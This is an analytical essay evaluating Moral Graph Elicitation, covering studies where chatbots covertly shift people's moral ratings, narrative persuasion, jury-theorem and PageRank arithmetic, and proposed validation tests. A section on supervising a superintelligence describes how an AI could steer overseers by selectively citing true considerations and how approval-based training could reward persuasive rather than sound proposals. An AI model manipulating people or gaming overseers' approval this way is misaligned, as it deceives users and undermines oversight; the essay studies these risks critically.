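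Neither study asked models to judge who had become wiser. Developers can also reduce such biases. Russo and colleagues brought models' answers considerably closer to people's by giving the models sets of values that people tend to mention on each topic. A simpler remedy for MGE would be to have several models each write the story in both directions.

### Moving people's moral judgments

Experiments with chatbots show that a model can change people's moral judgments in a few minutes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong, mostly in their early twenties, rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. After rating four of the scenarios, participants discussed each one for five minutes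 with a chatbot that posed as neutral but had been instructed to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. After rating the other four, they chatted about harmless topics such as cats and dogs.

Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and later to 4.7. Ratings of the other scenarios hardly changed overall. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the one that talked about pets.

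Teng and colleagues conclude that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because they don't report asking anyone directly. The sample was also small, and only 47 people returned after two weeks. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers checked for this drift and found none during the session. Over the next two weeks, however, high ratings also fell for scenarios that participants hadn't discussed, so part of the lasting change would probably have happened without the chatbot. Some of the immediate change could also have come from just thinking about a case for five minutes, since the other conversations weren't about morality.

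*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided the drift towards the middle by randomly assigning which side the chatbot argued. In the study, 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and the other argued that the best overall outcome is what counts. Two weeks later, the two groups still differed. A typical person from the first group was more attached to moral rules than about 70% of the second group, and a typical person from the second group cared more about outcomes than did about 77% of the first. At the end, participants again judged the same dilemmas they had discussed, so some may have remembered their earlier conclusions.

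In both experiments the chatbot had instructions to promote one side. GPT-4 had no such instructions when it interviewed people in the trial, so these results show how far a model could steer participants but don't measure how far GPT-4 steered them.

The comparison with deliberation is good if the story's reasoning moves voters. But *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) casts doubt on how much people use the reasoning. In the study, 1,269 people read advice on the trolley case in which pushing a stranger off a bridge would save five others, and then were asked about the case. The advice was either for or against pushing him. All of it came from ChatGPT, but some participants were told that it came from a moral advisor. Half the versions included an argument, and half gave only the recommendation.

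| Supposed source | Argument included | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice had a large effect, which was almost the same with or without an argument. People found advice with an argument more plausible, but they were no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a painful dilemma welcome any way out and find reasons for their choice afterwards.

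The experiment had no group without advice, and the researchers counted only people who correctly remembered the advice and its source, which may have excluded some who paid little attention to the advice. The experiment also covered only one, extreme dilemma. A transition story doesn't tell voters what to answer, but they can easily see which value it favours. If that is enough to influence them, the story's reasoning may not inform their votes as Klingefjord and colleagues hope.

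### How persuasive is a short printed story?

Research on stories in general suggests a smaller effect. *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) combined dozens of studies and found that stories shift beliefs (a correlation of 0.17) and attitudes (0.19) towards the view they express. A correlation of that size is roughly equivalent to 59 of every hundred readers taking the story's side, compared with 41 of every hundred people who hadn't read it. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* combined 25 studies and found a correlation of only 0.063. The effect was significant for audio and video stories but not for printed ones.

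*Changing beliefs or changing behavior?* suggests that stories may persuade because readers who are absorbed in the events and identify with a character are less able and less inclined to argue back. But it finds the evidence on using stories to correct false beliefs inconclusive, and notes that very short texts may not absorb readers. Each of MGE's stories is a single printed paragraph, so we might expect them to have little power to persuade.

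However, these studies measured whether readers changed their own views, which MGE doesn't require. A strict father can go on believing in discipline and still agree that this narrator, who was exhausted and is now thriving, became wiser. GPT-4 made up everything he knows about the narrator. The program then counts his answer as a vote for curiosity over discipline whenever motivation is an issue. A story could therefore decide the vote without changing its readers' opinions.

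The way a story is told can also affect how people feel about those who disagree with them. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025), participants read stories about a civic issue that an AI composed from people's contributions. Stories built mainly from experiences led participants to respect and trust people with other perspectives more than stories built mainly from opinions did. Some of the respect that MGE's participants gained for one another may also have come from how the stories were told. That would be a benefit, but it wouldn't show that their verdicts were right.

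### Checking the moral proposals of a more capable AI

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that people could one day use a moral graph to supervise a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The AI would propose new values and arrows and explain its reasoning. People would check each step, or weaker AI systems would do so and people would check those systems. The researchers see the trial as a first sign that this could work, because participants could assess moves between values that they had not made themselves.

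In its 2023 report, the Meaning Alignment Institute set three conditions for this, which the later paper leaves out. Sound moral reasoning must be hard to fake, so that the AI can't produce reasoning that "sounds good" for whatever move it chooses. People must still be able to check the reasoning. And a series of sound steps must not lead to a biased or bizarre graph.

Current chatbots already put the first condition in doubt. The instructions for Teng and colleagues' chatbot said it could make people stricter by bringing up foreseeable harm and the alternatives that someone had ignored, or more lenient by bringing up pressure on the person and whether the damage was reversible. All of these are worth considering, so the chatbot could steer people just by choosing which ones to mention. It didn't have to say anything false, and a person who checked each statement would find nothing wrong.

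The average rating moved by only about half a point in one direction and a little over a point in the other, so people did resist to some extent. But a more capable AI would probably argue better, and its training could make the problem worse. Röttger and colleagues think AI distorts people's opinions because developers train models to write text that human raters like. If developers rewarded an AI for moral proposals that people approved, it would learn to write proposals that win approval, which may not be sound.

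We can't tell from the trial whether MGE meets the first condition, because all the stories were supposed to show plausible gains. Participants very rarely disagreed enough about an arrow's direction to block it. This could be because GPT-4 proposed good moves or because people will accept almost any well-written story. Showing other participants the same moves in reverse would help distinguish these explanations.

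The second condition can be partly met. If an AI argued for curiosity on the grounds that children who follow their interests learn more, researchers could test that claim. The moral part of the argument is harder to check. In the studies of moral reasoning, people tended to prefer arguments above their own level but had trouble ranking them against each other. They might be impressed by a superintelligence's argument and still be unable to tell it from a good imitation. Weaker AI systems could help, but today's models have a narrow range of values, and their verdicts change with the narrator's point of view.

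The third condition could fail even if people judged every step well. Suppose voters approve a move from discipline to curiosity, then from curiosity to letting children choose what they study, and then to letting them decide whether to study at all. Each story might describe a real improvement in one family's life. A parent who began by wanting the homework done would probably reject the last value if they saw it at the start, but MGE's voters judge one move at a time and never have to compare the first value with the last.

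## Does combining many judgments cancel their errors?

Klingefjord and colleagues want a moral graph to become wiser as more people take part. Whether it does depends on what happens to errors when a program turns votes into arrows and arrows into a ranking. More votes make an arrow more trustworthy only if voters are right more often than wrong and don't all make the same mistakes. One wrong arrow in an important place can also change which value wins.

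### Fifteen votes on one arrow

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how the accuracy of a majority depends on the accuracy of its members. Suppose 15 people vote independently on whether the narrator of a story became wiser, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The chance that exactly *k* people are right is C(15, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁵⁻ᵏ, where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 15. Adding this up for *k* from 8 to 15 gives the chance that the majority is right, about 79%.

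| Independent voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 60% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

This result, the jury theorem, is a strong argument for consulting ordinary people. A crowd of 101 mediocre judges does better than one judge who is right 95% of the time. But if the judges are wrong more often than right, adding more makes the majority more likely to be wrong. That could happen in a story where the firmer value was wiser but most judges like gentle advice.

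The size of the majority also matters. Suppose a story is equally likely to show a real gain in wisdom or not, and voters are right 60% of the time. Each vote in the majority's lead then multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A majority of 8 to 7 is right 60% of the time, no better than a single voter, while a majority of 12 to 3 is right about 97% of the time. Both produce the same arrow under the majority rule. The stricter rule in the Meaning Alignment Institute's report on the trial would drop the 8–7 arrow, which is a good reason to prefer it.

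In the 2023 trial, the average edge had at most 15 votes. The average was probably lower, because some votes presumably went to possible edges that the Institute left out for having too few votes. Neither account of the trial gives the count for each edge, but the Institute has released the data behind the graph.

### Mistakes that voters share

The jury theorem assumes that voters make their mistakes independently. If they tend to go wrong on the same stories, 15 votes contain less information than they seem to. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that would measure the share of yes answers equally precisely:

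effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the number of votes and *r* is the correlation between any two of them. If *r* is 0.2, 15 votes are worth 15/3.8, or about four, independent votes. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so even a million such votes would be worth only about five.

Votes can be correlated even if voters don't copy each other. Suppose voters are right 75% of the time on two-thirds of the stories, but only 30% of the time on the other third, because something in those stories misleads most people. On average they are right 60% of the time, and their votes have a correlation of about 0.2. A majority of 15 gets 67% of the stories right, instead of the 79% it would get if the votes were independent. A majority of a million would do no better, because it would get almost all of the misleading third wrong.

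Nobody seems to have measured this correlation for wisdom judgments, and 0.2 is only an illustration. But even a correlation of 0.05 would make 15 votes worth only about nine independent ones, and there are good reasons to expect some correlation in the trial. The voters were all Americans, and they read stories by the same language model. The program also showed people stories about values similar to their own, so the voters on any one arrow probably resembled each other more than a random 15 of the 500 would have. They may have understood those values better than others did, but they may also have shared blind spots. More votes would average out errors from people's day-to-day wavering, but would not correct errors that the voters share.

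### How PageRank scores a card

A good way to picture PageRank is as a reader wandering through the moral graph. At each card, the reader follows one of the outgoing arrows with a probability of 0.85, the customary setting, and otherwise jumps to a card at random. If a card has no outgoing arrows, the reader always jumps at random. A card's score is the share of time the reader spends on it in the long run:

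score of a card = 0.15/*N* + 0.85 × (*S* + *T*/*N*)

*N* is the number of cards. *S* is the support this card gets from the cards with an arrow to it. Each of those cards divides its score equally among its outgoing arrows. *T* is the total score of the cards with no outgoing arrows, which PageRank spreads evenly over all the cards.

Suppose there are four cards, with arrows from A to B, from B to C and from D to C. No arrows lead to A or D, so each gets only the minimum score, *m*, that every card receives from random jumps. B gets *m* plus 0.85 of A's score, or 1.85*m*. C gets *m* plus 0.85 of B and D's combined scores, or about 3.42*m*. The four scores must add up to 1, so *m* is about 0.14.

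| Verdict on B and C | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C is wiser | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| B is wiser | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| No arrow | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Reversing the one arrow between B and C swaps their ranks. In this small graph, counting incoming arrows would produce the same swap. PageRank differs from counting when a lot of support passes through a single arrow.

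Suppose five cards have arrows to B, and B has one to C. C then wins with 0.35 to B's 0.33, although C has one incoming arrow and B has five. Klingefjord and colleagues intend this result. The people who ranked B above the five other cards may never have seen C, and if C really is wiser than B, C should win. But if the arrow from B to C is wrong, the support of five correct arrows goes to the wrong card. A vote of 8 to 7 could decide that arrow's direction. With the arrow reversed, B scores 0.50 and C drops to 0.08, level with the five other cards.

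C would stay ahead with six cards pointing to B, and fall just behind with seven. So one arrow from a well-supported card can outweigh six from obscure ones. Such influential arrows often connect two good values, where people's judgments are probably least accurate. Longer chains are also more likely to contain an error. If each arrow independently has a 79% chance of being right, a chain of three has about a 49% chance of being right throughout.

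### Comparisons that nobody made

PageRank gives the same minimum score to a card that lost every comparison and a card that nobody compared with anything. The language model pairs only cards that seem closely related, so a wise but unusual value might never be paired with another and would then stay at the bottom even though nobody had voted against it.

The choice of pairs also affects the scores of cards outside those pairs. In the four-card example, suppose the model writes one more story, and voters judge a new card, E, wiser than D. D's support is now divided between C and E, so C's score falls even though nobody has compared C with E. Dividing support this way makes sense for web pages, because a link from a page with hundreds of links is a weak recommendation. But in a moral graph, the number of arrows leaving a card depends partly on how many stories the model happened to write about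 it.

Removing contested arrows can change the ranking too. Klingefjord and colleagues report leaving out the arrow when they couldn't resolve a conflict between two values, which happened about 4% of the time. The graph then has no recommendation between the two, and the trained model can use its discretion. This is a sensible way to treat real disagreement, but PageRank still scores both cards. In the four-card example, B and C tie without the arrow between them. In the example with five cards pointing to B, leaving out the arrow to C gives B 0.47 and C 0.09. A developer who looked only at those scores would think B had won easily, even though people couldn't agree.

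The program picks winners for each context, such as "when motivation is an issue". If it uses only that context's arrows, each ranking may also depend on very few of the 100, and any one arrow can matter a great deal.

### Why a tidy graph can be wrong

The trial's graph had only one small cycle, and Klingefjord and colleagues call it coherent. But a lack of cycles is little evidence that the arrows are right, although a graph full of cycles would show that some are wrong. Reversing every arrow would leave the number of cycles unchanged, but the graph would then favour the values that participants judged less wise. A population that ranked values by how gentle they sound would also produce a graph without cycles.

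The program itself can also keep cycles out of the graph. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that the program doesn't create edges that would form cycles. In its August 2023 design, the Institute also suggested deleting the edges around a cycle and erasing related votes, because it expected cycles to appear where groups were defending their own interests. In the same document, it argues that passing votes along a chain is especially fair when a graph has no cycles, since people then roughly agree about which direction leads to greater wisdom. That argument works only if the cycles were absent to begin with, because a graph doesn't show agreement if a developer has deleted its cycles. This hardly mattered in the trial, which had a single cycle, but it could matter a lot in a larger graph built by people from countries with very different moral traditions.

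### If B is wiser than A, and C is wiser than B

PageRank assumes transitivity when it counts support for B as support for C. If B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C should also be wiser than A. Klingefjord and colleagues cite participants' reactions to the finished graph as evidence that this holds for at least one step. Most participants thought their own value was fairly placed between its two neighbours. But nobody asked them to compare those neighbours with each other, which is what a test of transitivity requires.

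There is better evidence that individuals can be consistent in this way. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave 1,745 people a dilemma about a country that is certain to win a war. The country can fight the enemy's army, in which case many soldiers will die, or it can bomb civilians to force an earlier surrender. It can also do some of each. In one version, 6 million soldiers die if there is no bombing, and about six soldiers are saved for every four civilians killed. Participants chose the outcome they felt was morally right in 21 versions with different numbers.

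The researchers counted an inconsistency whenever someone's choices implied both that one outcome was more right than another and that the other was at least as right. They included contradictions that appeared only through a chain of several choices, so the test covers transitivity. Between 71% and 78% of participants had no inconsistencies, depending on how the researchers described the war. Simulated people who answered at random had a median of 61 inconsistencies. Compromises are harder to keep consistent than always sparing the civilians, but around 60% of the participants who chose compromises still had no inconsistencies.

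The study challenges psychologist Joshua Greene's theory of moral thinking. Greene replied that his theory allows for compromises too, but Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer in *Reply to Greene* that it can't explain compromises this consistent. The dispute is about how people reach such judgments, and it doesn't weaken the evidence that the judgments are consistent.

The war dilemma is easier than MGE's task in one respect, because every outcome consists of numbers of soldiers and civilians, whereas discipline and curiosity have no common unit. The study also suggests that judgments can be chained safely only within one context. Guzmán and colleagues estimated that participants gave civilian lives a weight of 0.61, and soldiers' lives 0.39, when neither group had wanted the war. When the soldiers had volunteered, the weight on civilians rose to 0.80. People were consistent under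 each description, but someone who combined judgments from both could easily have found contradictions.

A more serious problem is that the arrows in a moral graph come from groups, and a group can be inconsistent even if all its members are consistent. This is another of Condorcet's discoveries. Suppose that voters fall into three equal groups, which rank three values from wisest to least wise:

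- curiosity, family environment, discipline
- family environment, discipline, curiosity
- discipline, curiosity, family environment

Two-thirds of the voters think curiosity is wiser than the family environment, two-thirds think the family environment is wiser than discipline, and two-thirds think discipline is wiser than curiosity. If voters are asked about all three pairs, the graph has a cycle. But if the language model never writes a story about discipline and curiosity, the arrows run from discipline to the family environment to curiosity, and curiosity wins. If the model instead leaves out the pair of curiosity and the family environment, the family environment wins, and if it leaves out the family environment and discipline, discipline wins. In each of these three cases the graph has no cycle, and the winner depends on which pair the model left out.

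Combining judgments can also hide inconsistency. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested five language models. They showed the models pairs of short descriptions, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's exam answers, and asked which act was morally worse. Each act violated one of seven principles, including fairness, loyalty and the avoidance of physical harm. Each model answered 12 sets of 21 questions, with one question in each set for every pair of principles. The sets varied in how serious the violations were and in which description came first.

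A single ranking of the seven principles could account for the models' answers in 36 of the 60 sets. This is far more than chance would produce, since only about 0.24% of all possible answer patterns fit a ranking. But the model followed its ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only 8 sets. In 26 of the 30 cases where the researchers could compare the two presentation orders, changing the order altered the ranking or how the answers failed to fit one.

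When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over its 12 sets, most of this disorder disappeared. Four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. For three of them, the averaged ranking didn't match the one from any individual set. The models might have been more consistent if they had used step-by-step reasoning, as many current systems do. But the same problem can arise with people, because a moral graph could show a clear order of values that few or none of its participants hold.

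Human judgments may be more consistent than the models' were. Wasson and colleagues modelled their study on a 2025 study by Regenwetter and colleagues, which they say found that people's moral judgments are transitive. That is encouraging for chains of judgments by one person. In MGE, however, different people usually vote on each link, and the language models, whose consistency is in doubt, choose which links to offer.

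### Does expertise rise to the top?

Klingefjord and colleagues have one piece of evidence that PageRank finds wisdom that a vote would miss. Among the participants who discussed the question from the Christian girl considering an abortion, they looked for people with relevant experience. A language model searched the interviews and found 60 who said they had had or considered an abortion. These participants had produced 20 different values, the most common being "Informed Autonomy". As more participants' votes came in, this value rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

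The difference between the two rankings shows that PageRank wasn't just measuring popularity. It fits the idea that people who held other values recognised "Informed Autonomy" as wiser. But one arrow from a well-supported card could have had the same effect, as in the example where C overtakes B with a single incoming arrow. We would need to see which arrows raised its rank and how many votes each had.

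It's also unclear how much this value reflects expertise. Only about 13 of the 60 people who had considered an abortion expressed it, and Klingefjord and colleagues don't say how common it was among everyone else. If it was just as common among people who had never faced the decision, its rise isn't evidence about expertise. Considering an abortion gives someone valuable knowledge of what the decision is like, but it doesn't guarantee good judgment about how to advise others, and the 60 participants didn't all draw the same lesson from it.

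Klingefjord and colleagues write in their abstract that MGE "often" brings expert values to the top, but they show the path of only one. Some values have to rise and others fall as votes come in, so one rising value is weak evidence of a pattern. This case shows that a value can rise in the graph without gaining in direct votes. To tell whether experience played a part, we would need to know what happened to the other 19 values, and to the values of people without that experience.

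At least one of the 19 probably did badly. The woman whose value was "Religious Adherence" had once been ready to have an abortion, so she is presumably one of the 60. Other participants judged "Faith-anchored personal growth" wiser than her value. They may have been right, but in her case the graph reflects the crowd's judgment over that of someone with experience.

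## What tests would show that wisdom judgments are valid?

Nobody has a list of value changes that everyone accepts as wise, so researchers can't mark voters' answers right or wrong. Psychologists face the same problem when they measure something they can't observe directly, such as anxiety. They can still assess a measure by checking whether its results agree with other measures of the same thing, differ from measures of different things, and predict related outcomes.

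### Validation without an answer key

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained how to judge whether a psychological test is valid. A construct is an attribute that researchers infer from what people do, and a test has construct validity to the degree that its scores reflect that attribute. Researchers use a theory of the attribute to predict how the scores should behave if the test measures it, then check whether the scores behave that way.

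One of their invented examples is a questionnaire whose scores predict how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The questionnaire could be measuring either proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety becomes the better explanation if the scores also predict how poorly people think after painful electric shocks and are almost unrelated to their career aims.

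Tests of wisdom judgments can start with a crude standard. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot or cold. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch and fit physical theory, so today we would trust the thermometer if the two disagreed. Researchers could likewise start with changes that nearly everyone would call wise, such as a parent no longer ruling by fear, and test which ways of asking people best identify those changes.

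*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) argues that a test can be invalid because it correlates too highly with measures of something else. In one of the studies it reanalysed, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test of both qualities. Their ratings of the two qualities correlated at 0.74, but the honesty ratings correlated with the word-association measure of honesty at only 0.12. The children may have given classmates they liked high marks for everything.

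MGE collects wisdom judgments only by asking voters about a short, fluent story in which someone moves from one value to another and is happier for it. If people generally like such stories, they will agree whatever the two values are. Most of the tests below therefore vary either the method or the values and hold the other constant.

Cronbach and Meehl also warn that people who define a construct differently won't accept the same evidence for it. A "wiser" value could be one that really is better (moral truth), one the person would stand by after thinking it over (reflective endorsement), or one that wins under a fair procedure (fairness). The table lists eight tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Where costs are similar, the test that could settle more comes first.

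| Test | What it takes | How much it could settle | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories in both directions | One short survey | A lot | All three |
| Separate questions about wisdom, agreement and writing | One short survey | A lot | Moral truth and endorsement |
| Empty decoy cards | Extra items in a survey | A fair amount | Moral truth |
| The same votes weeks later | Inviting voters back | Little, unless the votes change a lot | Fairness |
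| New voters, countries and story-writers | Several repeats of the trial | A fair amount | Fairness, and moral truth indirectly |
| Judges who have lived by both values | A long search for participants | A fair amount | Endorsement and moral truth |
| Blind comparison of advice | Two models and many users | A lot about usefulness | Endorsement |
| Following people over time | Several years | Most about endorsement | Endorsement |

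These tests can show whether judges respond to things that could make a value better or to things that couldn't, such as a happy ending. They can't prove that the value is better. If the cheap tests go badly, a developer has little reason to pay for the others.

### Every story in both directions

In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 chose which way each story went. To find out how much this mattered, researchers would have a model write two stories for each pair of cards. For example, one narrator would move from discipline to curiosity, and the other would do the reverse. Both would correct a specific mistake and end up equally content. Half the readers, chosen at random, would judge one story, and the rest would judge the other.

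The stories have to be equally good, but a model biased towards autonomy may write a weaker story in favour of discipline. People who live by discipline could edit that story. Other readers, who don't know the purpose of the study, could then rate how believable and well written each story is, and the researchers would use only pairs with similar ratings.

The following results are invented.

| Approve the move to curiosity | Approve the move to discipline | Gap | What the researchers would conclude |
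|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 60 points | The values largely decide the verdict |
| 80% | 70% | 10 points | Most approval would go to either story |
| 80% | 80% | 0 points | The verdicts don't rank the values |
| 55% | 75% | −20 points | An arrow to curiosity would point the wrong way |

Suppose the second row is correct. With only the story about curiosity, a developer would see 80% approval and think the case was strong. But 70% also approve of a narrator who learned the opposite lesson, so only the ten-point gap can be attributed to the values. Under the majority rule, each story would add an arrow to the graph, and the two arrows would form a cycle, with each value ranked above the other. Klingefjord and colleagues ignored the arrows in their trial's one small cycle when they picked the winning values. A developer who did the same here would have no arrow between discipline and curiosity.

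Even that ten-point gap could be due to chance. With 100 readers per story, the margin of error puts the true gap between about −2 and 22 points. Researchers would need about 290 readers per story to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap. They could save money by testing 30 pairs of stories with 20 readers per story, which would estimate the average gap to within about five points but leave the gap for each pair uncertain.

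The scheme would pass if the gaps were large for most arrows, including those between the highest-ranked values. If they were large only when one of the values was crude, the graph could still be used to reject bad values, but not to choose among good ones. If they were small everywhere, the writer of the stories would influence the result more than the voters, and the procedure would be hard to call fair.

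Voters who approve of both moves may be right about each person rather than gullible. A rigid person may need more curiosity and a scattered person more discipline, in which case both narrators did become wiser. But the developer would then have no reason to rank one value above the other.

Nobody appears to have run this test on MGE. Krügel and colleagues did something similar with the trolley problem. They gave different people opposite advice about the same case, and most people agreed with whichever advice they got. Transition stories are less direct than advice, so they may have a smaller effect.

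### Wiser, more agreeable or better written?

A large gap between the two directions could still come from a shared liking for gentle values. To check for this, researchers could randomly divide people into four equal groups and show every group the same 50 pairs of cards. Two groups say which value is wiser, a third says which value they agree with more, and the fourth says which card is better written. The researchers then calculate what share of each group chose each card, and correlate the groups' shares across the 50 pairs.

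Suppose the judgments of the two groups who were asked about wisdom correlate with each other at 0.80. If they also correlate at 0.80 with the judgments of the group who were asked about agreement, asking about wisdom has added nothing, and the developer could hold an ordinary vote. Campbell and Fiske describe a failure of this kind from the 1930s. Parts of a test of social intelligence correlated with one another no better than they did with parts of a test of general mental ability, so there was no sign that the test measured anything separate from general mental ability.

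A correlation of 0.50 with agreement would be more encouraging. Some overlap is natural, since people presumably try to hold the values they think are wise. Overlap with writing quality is harder to justify. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if creativity has nothing to do with knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variation (0.40 squared) must come from something other than creativity. Likewise, if writing quality has nothing to do with wisdom, a correlation of 0.40 between wisdom ratings and writing quality would mean that at least 16% of the reliable differences between cards' wisdom ratings came from something other than wisdom.

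The answers also have to show that people are looking beyond their own values. For example, people whose own card is about discipline should call curiosity wiser more often than they say they agree with it. If they don't, the wording has changed their answers without helping them do this.

Using separate groups matters because people who have just said what they prefer may adjust their other answers to match. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen. In the study, a language model drafted ten principles for AI from people's reasons for preferring certain answers and from their general views on how AI should behave. An older method produced another ten by guessing the principles from people's choices alone.

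Of 51 Americans who compared the two lists, 41 preferred the new one for themselves and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the country. On moral grounding, 43 scored the new list higher and 2 scored it lower. Participants gave these scores after choosing a favourite, though, so some may have scored the lists to match that choice.

Another 50 people rated single principles without seeing the complete lists, and the advantage disappeared. On all nine questions, including moral grounding, principles from the older method scored slightly higher on average, although most differences were within the margin of error. Bell and colleagues conclude that the quality of a list depends on more than the quality of its individual principles. This is plausible, because people comparing whole lists could notice that one left out safety or fairness. MGE's voters see only single moves, so researchers should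 also ask a group to judge the complete set of winning values.

### Cards that mean nothing

Rest's test of moral reasoning included lofty-sounding but meaningless items to catch people who chose by tone. MGE could do the same at almost no extra cost. For example, an invented decoy card might be called "Radiant Alignment" and say that a chatbot should attend to "moments when truth meets its own depth". A model would write a story in which someone gives up discipline for this value and feels at peace.

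Some decoys should be harder to spot. One might list both honesty and tact without guidance on which comes first. Another could pair a sensible card with a story in which the narrator learns nothing. For example, a woman stops relying on discipline in the month she gets a better job, and is happier because of the job. Judges who respond to reasons should approve of this change less often than one in which she corrects a mistake.

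The results would support the scheme if voters approved real moves far more often than decoys, and if the arrows stayed the same after researchers removed the voters who approved decoys. If a meaningless card regularly beat a plain but useful one, the cards at the top of the moral graph could be whichever ones sounded most profound. The trial gives some cause for concern, since participants picked cards from other scenarios as often as cards from their own.

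Researchers could also check whether some participants tend to vote yes regardless of the story. Cronbach and Meehl mention a reasoning test whose scores depended heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. Each participant in the trial judged three stories. If 70% of all votes were yes and nobody had a habit of voting yes, about 34% of participants (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) would vote yes all three times. A much higher figure would suggest that some people had this habit, unless they had seen three especially good stories.

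### The same votes a month later

For a retest, researchers would invite voters back after three or four weeks and show them the same stories with new names and in a new order. They would count how many votes changed and, more importantly, how many arrows changed.

Boerstler and colleagues' studies of who should get a kidney are a useful model. They switched the patients' left and right positions and shuffled the order of their traits to make repeated cases harder to recognise. In the second study, each repeated case appeared twice in a session, which helps separate changes in answers over minutes from changes over days. Participants also had to confirm every choice and reversed fewer than 2% of them, so accidental choices probably don't explain the changes.

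If about one vote in seven switched sides, as with the moral dilemmas, arrows with large majorities would remain, but close ones often wouldn't. A developer could accept this and drop the close arrows. If a third of all arrows disappeared or reversed, the ranking would depend on which week people voted, which is unfair to everyone who took part. OpenAI reports that many teams in the grant programme that funded the MGE trial found that public opinion changed often, even from day to day, and suggests that this could affect how often such consultations should take place.

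Passing this test would prove little, because a voter who always prefers the gentler value would pass easily. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between two very similar ways of measuring something, and validity as agreement between two very different ones.

### New voters, new countries and new writers

Repeating the trial with another 500 Americans would show whether its arrows arose by chance. Changing the voters and the writer separately would be more informative. Researchers could use one set of cards in the United States, Nigeria and China, and have three writers produce the stories in each country. Two writers might be language models from different companies, and the third a group of novelists. This would give nine graphs to compare.

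If the nine graphs were unrelated, any two would still agree by chance on the direction of about half their shared arrows. Agreement on 85% or 90% would be a good result. If graphs by the same writer agreed across countries, but graphs by different writers disagreed within a country, the writer would be the main influence on the ranking. The opposite pattern would suggest that the graphs reflect local taste.

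Disagreement between countries would count heavily against one of the project's original aims. The Meaning Alignment Institute wrote in its first report on the trial that it wanted a single model that people around the world could consider wise. A developer could still build a separate graph for each country, but would have less reason to call the winning values wise rather than locally popular. Agreement between countries would be better evidence of moral truth, because a prejudice would have to be very widespread to produce it.

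A related project has passed part of this test. OpenAI had asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries how its models should answer difficult prompts. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned the responses into lists of criteria for a good answer. For a question about universal basic income, for example, the criteria included citing evidence from real trials and giving the arguments on both sides. The researchers used the criteria to score new answers to 140 of the prompts, then recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries to rank those answers.

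People in both groups preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores matched the combined order for about 75% of pairs. So criteria written by one group can partly predict what another group will like. Hitzig and colleagues don't claim that the criteria describe correct answers, and nobody judged whether they were wise. But MGE hasn't yet passed even this kind of test with new people and new answers.

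### Judges who have lived by both values

Cronbach and Meehl describe how Thurstone and Chave validated a scale of attitudes towards the church by comparing the scores of church members and people who didn't attend. Going to church isn't the same as approving of it, so scores didn't have to match attendance perfectly. But if the two groups had scored alike, it would have been hard to believe that the scale measured those attitudes.

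Having lived by two values should help someone judge which is wiser, though it doesn't guarantee a wise judgment. Researchers could look for parents who relied on discipline for at least a year and on curiosity for at least another year, and ask a partner or teacher to confirm it. They would recruit equal numbers who had moved in each direction, so that the result didn't just reflect which move was more common. If one parent in twenty qualified, they would have to screen about 2,000 to find 100.

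These parents would judge the same stories as everyone else. The best result for MGE would be if parents who had moved in opposite directions mostly agreed on which value was wiser, and ordinary voters had already chosen the same one. This would support the idea that people can recognise wisdom they haven't lived through.

Wisdom judgments could fail this test in two ways. Each group might prefer the value it ended up with, which would suggest that people mostly learn from experience to like their current lives. Or the experienced parents might agree with one another and disagree with the crowd, which would mean there is something to know about discipline and curiosity that the moral graph failed to capture.

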